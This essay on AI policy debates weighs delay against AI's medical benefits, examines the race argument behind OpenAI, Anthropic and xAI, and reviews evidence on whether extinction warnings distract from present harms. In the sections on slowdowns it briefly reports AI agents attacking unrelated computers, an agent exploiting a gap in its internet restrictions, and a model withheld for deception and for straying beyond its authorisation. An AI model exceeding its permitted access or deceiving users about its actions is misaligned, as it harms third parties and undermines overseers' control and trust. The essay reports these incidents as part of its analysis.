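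The figure of 2.5 percent is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over the average 40 years of remaining life, as if a child and a 90-year-old were equally likely to die next year. Among 8.2 billion people, that implies 205 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about 62 million. At that lower rate, the same year of waiting would save about 164 million lives in expectation and lose about 50 million. The death rate would move closer to 2.5 percent over several decades as today's population aged, but the shorter waits in the table are probably too short.

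The eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years if people value each later year 3 percent less than the one before. If the risk is 50 percent and safety research achieves nothing, the advice changes from launching at once to never launching. Bostrom considers it more realistic that safety research will speed up once AGI exists and researchers can test it. In that case, he usually finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from haste, because they have less to lose or less time to wait.

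Bostrom's paper dismayed some of his admirers. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds it strange that a philosopher known for taking future people into account has left them out, and objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. He doubts they would, because he thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

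Consent matters here because the calculation doesn't distinguish between sharing a risk and sacrificing people. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Some of his readers noticed that a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would produce an average of 42 years, which is more than the 40 people would average without it. Hardly anyone would approve of that launch, and any side constraint against killing forbids it.

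Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any policy, and that anyone choosing the best date would have to consider much that he leaves out. Haggstrom sees this caveat as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. Even so, the two papers reverse what critics of longtermism usually expect, because Bostrom recommends patience when he counts trillions of future people and is willing to take enormous risks for speed when he counts only the living.

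### How much safety would make a year's delay worthwhile?

A simpler calculation does not assume 1,400-year lives. About 62 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 6.2 million more deaths. A tenth is a generous assumption for the next few years but modest compared with what Amodei and Bostrom describe. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, so the delay would, on average, save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the probability of extinction by 6.2 million ÷ 8.2 billion, which is about 0.076 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 1,300.

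| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Break-even fall in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million lives | 0.076 points |
| The same, counted in years of life | 93 million years | 0.028 points |
| The same, but medicines arrive only three months later | 1.55 million lives | 0.019 points |
| AI prevents every death | 62 million lives | 0.76 points |

Counting years of life instead of lives favours delay because most people who die in a given year are old. The second row assumes that a patient saved by AI lives another 15 years, while extinction takes 40 years from the average person. If AI could also stop ageing, each patient would gain centuries, but extinction would take those centuries from everyone else too, so the answer would move back towards the one given by simply counting lives.

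If new drugs take ten years to reach patients, delaying AI by a year still leads to 6.2 million deaths, but they happen a decade from now instead of next year. The total falls only if something other than AI is holding medicine up. For example, hospitals might already have more promising drugs than they can test. In that case, a year without better AI might delay treatments by only three months. Amodei expects something like this, and warns that without reform, AI will overwhelm the system for approving drugs.

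A delay would also lead to fewer deaths if existing models can save many of the same lives as newer ones. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out that companies could stop building more powerful systems while everyone kept using the current ones, which might still transform medicine. The only deaths added by this kind of delay would be those that newer models would have prevented and current ones could not.

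These thresholds are low for anyone who takes extinction seriously. Evan Hubinger puts the risk above 10 percent, and removing a hundredth of that risk would more than justify a year's delay. The two-year delay that Amodei wants would lead to 12.4 million more deaths and would need to lower the risk by about 0.15 percentage points, so the reduction would not have to be great. But somebody who thinks the total risk is one in 10,000 could never justify a year's delay by this reasoning, because the total risk is smaller than the reduction required.

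Most of the quarrel is therefore about forecasts, and public debate provides some evidence for this. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction and found that the two arguments contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs. The differences came mainly from the speakers' predictions and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less from their values. The guests on one podcast are hardly representative of the public, and Andreessen and Haggstrom do seem to differ about values as well.

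A delay also has to lower the risk, and it might not. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Computer chips could keep improving during the pause, so that AI made a dangerous leap when it ended. A pause could also come too early, achieve nothing and leave people unwilling to try again. If a delay does not lower the risk, the patients die without making anyone else safer. Andreessen would have a strong case against such a delay, but his claim covered "any deceleration".

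### What AI has done for patients so far

The best-known medicine designed with AI is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule, and says it went from protein to molecule in about 18 months. In a 12-week trial in China, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres among patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 among those on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients, split into four groups.

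In September 2026 Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators normally want before approving a medicine. The company calls it the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. Tests in people had begun by early 2022, so by then they would have lasted about eight years. The part that AI made faster took 18 months.

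Other AI-designed drugs have a mixed record. Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 80 to 90 percent had passed Phase 1 trials, which mainly check safety. This was better than the industry's usual rate. About 40 percent had passed Phase 2, where researchers first learn whether a drug works, and this was close to the historical average. The numbers were small and the drugs came from much weaker AI than exists today, so these results can't refute Amodei's forecast about far more powerful systems. But they show that designing molecules faster has not yet made it much easier to find ones that help patients.

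If time in trials is the main obstacle, the quickest way to save lives may be to change the trials. Amodei says that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system. He suggests that regulators prepare to accept AI predictions of whether a drug is toxic, and simulated comparison groups that would let companies recruit fewer patients. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths, getting its medicines to patients a year sooner would save the same 6.2 million lives as building the AI a year sooner, without requiring anyone to rush a dangerous model. Weaker testing could let harmful drugs through, however, so the number of lives saved might be smaller.

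Amodei wants independent testers to examine the most powerful AI models for four dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control, and wants the government to be able to block a release. He also wants governments to act faster on medicines that AI produces, because for uses of AI in fields such as medicine, he worries more that regulators will be too slow. These views are compatible, but someone who holds both cannot also claim that all regulation of AI leads to more deaths.

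### Protecting people without delaying a cure

Even if the delay argument succeeds, it justifies speed only in work that leads to treatments. Most of the harms that critics complain about come from other decisions. A company can raise data labellers' pay without slowing its research. It can change how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager while biologists keep using the same model to study proteins. Insilico designed rentosertib with its own specialised software before ChatGPT existed, so a rule for chatbots would not have delayed the drug.

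Protecting people sometimes does take time. Suppose that fitting filters to a data centre's gas turbines would postpone its opening by two weeks. If that delayed every medical benefit of AI by two weeks, and AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, fitting the filters would lead to about 240,000 deaths. No turbine harms that many people, so on this reasoning the company should leave the filters off. By the same reasoning, the company could ignore almost any safety rule, on a building site or in an office.

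The calculation is wrong because it treats all of medicine as dependent on one data centre. A frontier company has other data centres, uses much of their capacity for work such as writing code and answering office emails, and could give the medical researchers priority for two weeks. It could also have ordered the filters when it ordered the turbines. Only the delay that the company could not have avoided in these ways can be weighed against the neighbours' health, and the treatments it affects must still go through years of trials.

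A rule that holds back a whole model for months of testing is a harder case, because the scientists waiting for it may have no good substitute. But regulators could let hospitals and laboratories use the model under supervision while the tests for general release continued. If the company says that even this arrangement would lead to deaths, it should be able to name the research that would stop and estimate how much later patients would get the results.

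## Is building dangerous AI justified because others would build it anyway?

People who make the race argument can agree that AI might kill everybody, and that a year's delay would be worth the lives lost by waiting, and still go on building it. In their view, a careful company that waits alone does not delay the danger, because somebody less careful will build the technology first.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

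Sam Altman used this argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world but pay its researchers like a start-up. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the records of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

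By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were using the argument against one another. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI was meant to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis might create one, but they thought the control Musk was demanding could make Musk the dictator instead. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of making money in two or three years drive their decisions.

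Musk saw the threat from Google as a reason to find more money. In an email that Fortune (2024) quoted, he argued that only Tesla could give OpenAI any hope of competing, and even then only a small one. He later left OpenAI and launched xAI in July 2023. Hagy (2023) described xAI as racing OpenAI to build a superintelligence that would still serve human interests.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also promised to stop competing with and start assisting any careful project that came close to building AGI first. Anyone who sincerely accepts the race argument should be willing to make that promise, because the argument supports having careful people in the lead, whoever they are.

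Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several had led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic gave a reason for building frontier models that doesn't depend on building them before competitors do. It argued that the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers far behind the frontier might study the wrong systems. Anthropic admitted that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called the choice a balancing act.

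In the notes *Anthropic*, Matuschak found that statement unpersuasive because it did not discuss the incentives for Anthropic's founders, funders and employees to go faster, or how the company would affect other laboratories. Amodei has since answered the second complaint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

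Amodei still applies the race argument to other countries. In the same essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### Three premises and an invented example

A company that uses the race argument to justify its own existence needs three premises:

1. Others would build the technology anyway.
2. A careful company lowers the risk, either by leading or by changing what its rivals do.
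3. Its entry does not speed up the race enough to cancel that gain.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company leads and 10 percent if a careful one does. Suppose also that entering the race gives the careful company a 30 percent chance of leading. Its entry lowers the risk from 20 percent to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 percent. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, this 3-point reduction saves 246 million lives in expectation, not counting anyone yet to be born.

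But another competitor gives every company a reason to hurry. If the extra competition multiplies the risk by 1.25, regardless of which company leads, the total becomes 17 × 1.25 = 21.25 percent, which is higher than the 20 percent risk if the careful company had stayed out. Its entry lowers the risk only if the multiplier is below 20 ÷ 17, or about 1.18. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

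| Assumption | Risk with entry, before any extra haste | Entry helps if the multiplier is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 17 percent | 1.18 |
| The careful company has only a 10 percent chance of leading | 19 percent | 1.05 |
| The risk is 18 percent, not 10, if the careful company leads | 19.4 percent | 1.03 |
| The careless company copies some precautions, and its risk falls to 17 percent | 14.9 percent | 1.34 |
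| Without the careful company, there is a one-in-four chance that nobody builds the technology | 17 percent, up from 15 | No multiplier of 1 or more |

Nobody knows the real values, but the example shows that a company's good intentions do little to justify building dangerous AI if its methods are only slightly safer than its rivals'. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is therefore a problem for the race argument as well as for Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the Race to the Top. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", so spreading them doesn't justify drawing other companies into a faster race.

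### What rivals copied, and what competition changed

Most of the evidence that rivals copy Anthropic comes from Amodei. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in that practice "almost without fail". He does not name the companies or the practices.

A better example dates from September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of employees. Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. OpenAI had its own reasons, since its agents had recently broken into outside websites, and a promise doesn't guarantee that evaluators will get this access. Still, a rival publicly committed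 to a specific practice within days.

The evaluators' access also weakens Anthropic's original reason for building frontier models. If outsiders can study the most capable systems from inside the companies that make them, safety researchers have less need to found another company. But this arrangement is new, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's founders were wrong in 2021.

Anthropic's early restraint supports the premise that others would go ahead. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it then. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the release for about six months because it was unsure the model was safe. *Core views on AI safety* gives a different reason, that Anthropic chose to use the model for safety research first. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the commercial boom anyway. Anthropic released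 Claude only once public models had nearly caught up with it.

However, the argument has helped produce three new competitors. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's left OpenAI, and Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started xAI to compete with it. Since founders judge their own carefulness, the argument can justify any number of companies. Investors put $20 billion into xAI in a single round, and by November OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Some of this money would have gone into AI anyway, and nobody can say how much later today's models would have arrived without these companies. The premise about speed is therefore the hardest of the three to test, although the companies rely on it as much as on the others.

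Competition also seems to have weakened one of OpenAI's commitments. According to index.vn, OpenAI's April 2026 principles do not repeat its promise to step aside and help a careful rival finish first. OpenAI had always been the one to decide which rivals were careful, but omitting the promise still weakens its claim to be racing for humanity's sake.

### Money from the Gulf

In 2025 Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this would "enrich dictators". The company had earlier declined Saudi money, but it needed the capital to stay competitive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes the leaked message, in which he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow. According to The American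 Bazaar, he also wished Anthropic were not in this position.

Amodei was clearly using competition to justify a moral compromise. His proposal would make two authoritarian governments richer so that his company could keep up, which fits awkwardly with his reason for competing. He had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them.

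The compromise may be defensible, because a government that earns a return on its shares but gains no control over the technology is less dangerous than one that controls it. But if staying competitive is a good enough reason to take this money, it is also a reason to take more next year, or to take it from somebody worse. The company therefore needs some other rule for when to refuse.

Amodei openly presented the decision to his staff as a trade-off and did not claim it was harmless. The quoted passages do not mention future generations. The public learned of the trade-off only because someone leaked the message.

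### The autumn calls for a slowdown

Zvi pointed out in *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum* that by June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis had all said the industry should prepare to slow down together. In August more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter asking the US government to help pace development, according to The AI Daily Brief. Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

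Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to its task, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the danger from the weak models of that time. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria.

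Altman and Hassabis supported Amodei, and Musk replied, "Dario is right." For an American company, the "others" who would build AI anyway are largely these four men. If each would slow down provided the rest did, none of them can say that his rivals refuse to stop. They lack a way to make an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

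Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a proposed slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares these reactions with a mathematical model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. The players' choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In one outcome, both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. The American companies seem to be in roughly this position. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it, which is what Amodei fears from China. He proposes restricting China's supply of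 chips, but in the model the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe.

Chinese companies may also depend on the American ones to keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six or seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have nothing new to copy for about that long, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. The claim that others would build the technology anyway is therefore only partly true, because some of them can build it this fast only by learning from the leaders.

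Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of delay, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. A lead of several months would not allow a delay that long. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate such an agreement.

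### Can one company slow down alone?

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what it had done. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot.

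Neither step lasted long. OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, and on 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work. The cancellation also covered only one product. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI upgraded its smaller Sol model to version 6.1 at its developer conference, which AFP says took place the day after the cancellation.

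On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

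The AI Futures Project estimated how much Anthropic would delay dangerous capabilities by postponing one stage of its work. The median estimate was two to three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. The number is small partly because Anthropic continued the rest of its research, so it does not apply to a leading company stopping entirely. It also does not measure the benefit of better security, which could be large if it prevented a careless group from stealing the finished model.

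A shorter wait could matter more if the company repeated it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei wanted the industry to gain a year or two, but by their estimate even a 60-day wait, at the lower end of what he now asks Congress to require, would gain only about four months.

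Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody else saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risks. Meanwhile, the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

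Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain limit until researchers can understand and monitor them better. The limit would be based partly on how well the models predict text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but warn that companies could manipulate the measure.

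A leading company can slow down for a while and stay at the front, as Anthropic and OpenAI each did after giving up weeks or months. Anthropic held an earlier Mythos model back from February to June 2026. Amodei believes this lost the company much of a lead of several months, but it later sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its share price also rose about 7 percent on the morning he announced the training delay, although index funds were due to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

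When a company has chosen to delay its next model by six weeks, the race argument is a weaker excuse for its smaller harms. The company might truthfully say that it would lose the race if it stopped for five years, but it cannot easily say the same about spending two weeks fitting filters to its turbines or about paying data labellers properly.

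## Does talk of future catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction claim is that warnings of catastrophe, even sincere ones, take attention, money and lawmaking away from people whom AI is already harming. Testing it means comparing the attention that present harms get with the attention they would have got if people had talked less about extinction. Suppose a newspaper ran 10 stories a month about biased or faulty AI in 2022 and 30 a month in 2025. If it would have run 40 without the stories about extinction, those stories took attention away from present harms, even though coverage of present harms trebled.

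The answer may differ for public concern, news coverage and funding. People can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but newspapers have limited front-page space, and foundations can't spend the same money on both.

### The quarrel over the 2023 letters

The worry is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, link it to a 2016 article in which Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo complained of a "blind spot" in AI research. It became a public quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter warned about "nonhuman minds" that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in a literature review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence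 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament.

Critics replied within weeks. In June an editorial in the journal Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that such talk encouraged countries to race and let a narrow group of executives dominate the debate about regulation. At a conference that month, Timnit Gebru called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the Nature editorial, describes such critics as wanting to push the subject aside or into the distant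 future.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, has since published a harsher version of this argument. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that tobacco companies fought regulation by demanding more evidence of harm, while AI executives fight it by changing the subject to future dangers. The evidence is mostly about timing. American government documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. Then, while European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act and discussing deepfakes and discrimination, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium that none of them observed. Within months, von der Leyen was talking about extinction and praising the companies' voluntary rules.

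That sequence fits a deliberate strategy, but it also fits the simpler explanation that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, alarmed executives, journalists and officials at about the same time. The executives' failure to stop is also weak evidence of bad faith, since anyone who accepts the race argument would refuse to stop alone. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives met in secret to agree on a plan, and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked.

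### Experiments on public concern

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings about extinction reduce public concern about present harms. If they do, people who have just read such warnings should rate those harms as less serious than similar people who have not. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans; Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

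Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about AI's immediate dangers, another read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone. In Studies 1 and 3, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In Studies 2 and 3, they rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

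The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3 on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The *P* value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance, so the table gives values adjusted for this.

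| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

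Six of the seven ratings rose, and one of those rises is the only change that clearly passes the test. The impact rating in Study 2 fell by 0.42 points, as we would expect if the distraction claim were true, but the change just missed the threshold. The fall did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one. Study 3's reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so a true fall of much more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The fall in Study 2 may have been due to chance or to a contrast effect, in which losing a job looks less serious to somebody who has just read about the end of humanity, even if they care about unemployment as much as before.

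Whichever headlines they had read, participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi's title is firmer than their conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Their work is still the best evidence on the question, and it counts against the critics.

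It covers only part of what the critics say. Participants read five headlines once, while the public has been hearing about extinction for years. The control group read nothing, so the experiments measured the effect of adding warnings to whatever else people know, not the effect of replacing a story about a faulty hiring program with one about extinction. Participants could also rate both dangers as serious, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose which to work on.

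Some defenders have overlooked these limits. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post, treats the experiments as proof that the whole claim is false. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that debate about long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments weigh against an effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

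Warnings about extinction also seem to be poor at winning supporters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and warnings about extinction had the least, in every demographic group. Campaigns about extinction are therefore unlikely to draw attention away from a campaign about jobs. But critics could instead complain that a group that spends its advertising budget on extinction may win fewer supporters for any kind of AI law than if it had talked about jobs.

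Polls are less useful than experiments here because pollsters do not control what people have heard. If worry about extinction, jobs and misinformation all rose in autumn 2026, the hacking incidents and the calls for a slowdown could have raised all three, and worry about jobs might have risen further without the talk of extinction. If worry about data centres rose while worry about extinction fell, the cause might be electricity bills. A pollster could learn more by interviewing the same people several times and comparing those who came across the warnings with similar people who did not.

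### What newspapers cover

If stories about extinction push out stories about present harms, coverage of those harms should fall whenever an unrelated event, such as an open letter, puts extinction in the news. Most studies of the press measure only how much coverage each subject gets.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 online articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI, and found that only 7.2 percent dealt with existential risk. About half (50.6 percent) dealt with harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 percent with legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. An article could count towards more than one subject. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the months of the open letters.

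Environmental harm got much less coverage, at 1.9 percent, so articles about existential risk outnumbered articles about AI's use of energy and water by almost four to one. People living beside a data centre could fairly complain about this imbalance. Right-leaning outlets gave more of their coverage to existential risk than left-leaning ones did (9.1 percent against 6.8) and less to the environment (0.7 percent against 2.4). Distraction would produce this pattern, but right-leaning editors may simply be less interested in the environment. The figures are approximate because a language model sorted the articles and made some obvious mistakes, and because the sample left out most paywalled articles.

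In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers put 20 percent of American articles about AI's negative effects under failures and limitations of AI systems. Within this group, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with flimsy safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about the annihilation of humankind. Counting the whole 20 percent as coverage of catastrophe would greatly overstate how much there was.

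The total amount of coverage of AI risks is not fixed, either. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) puts the share of Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks at 0.31 percent in 2016 and 7.70 percent in 2025. Even if half of those 2025 articles were about extinction, which is a generous assumption for the critics, the other half would make up 3.85 percent of all Journal articles, more than 12 times the share for all AI risks in 2016. The added AI stories must have displaced other stories, but those could have been about any subject. The critics could still be right that present harms would have had more space without the talk of extinction, as in the example of the newspaper that would have run 40 stories.

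Studies of tone give the critics little support. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to extract the moral of each story from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The words that set North American coverage of AI apart included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which are complaints about present harms. Piper and Pearman did not count stories about extinction separately, so they cannot show whether those stories draw attention away from present harms.

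If journalists do neglect data labellers and polluted towns, another possible reason is that they rely on product launches for stories. Reporters who work this way will miss the data labellers whether or not anyone mentions extinction. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a British study from 2018, five years before the open letters, in which nearly 60 percent of articles about AI followed an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

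The distraction may also be easier to find outside newspapers. Koçak and colleagues analysed Lex Fridman's podcast and counted 209 conclusions by guests about existential risk, 120 about employment and 98 about human relationships. People who learn about AI from long interviews with researchers and founders get a very different balance from newspaper readers. These listeners may include many of the people who work in AI or fund it.

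### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The critics have mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces, which leave some steps out. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, try to supply the missing steps. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the March 2023 letter, so the team is not neutral, but readers can check its reasoning for themselves. The reconstruction begins with a premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

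- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The other premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

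They accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the obvious cause and see no evidence that talk of extinction contributed. This goes too far, because fear of a rival's AI helped to produce OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which have since raised enormous sums. Still, more investment is a separate problem from distraction. If fear leads to more data centres, it adds to pollution, which may even draw more public attention to that harm.

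Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the May 2023 statement as well as executives. They attribute the executives' influence to money and power, which tobacco and energy executives also had. But those executives usually played down the dangers of their products, while Kayser-Bril complains that AI executives gain influence by playing up the dangers of theirs. The comparison explains why executives have influence, but it does not rule out that their warnings give them more.

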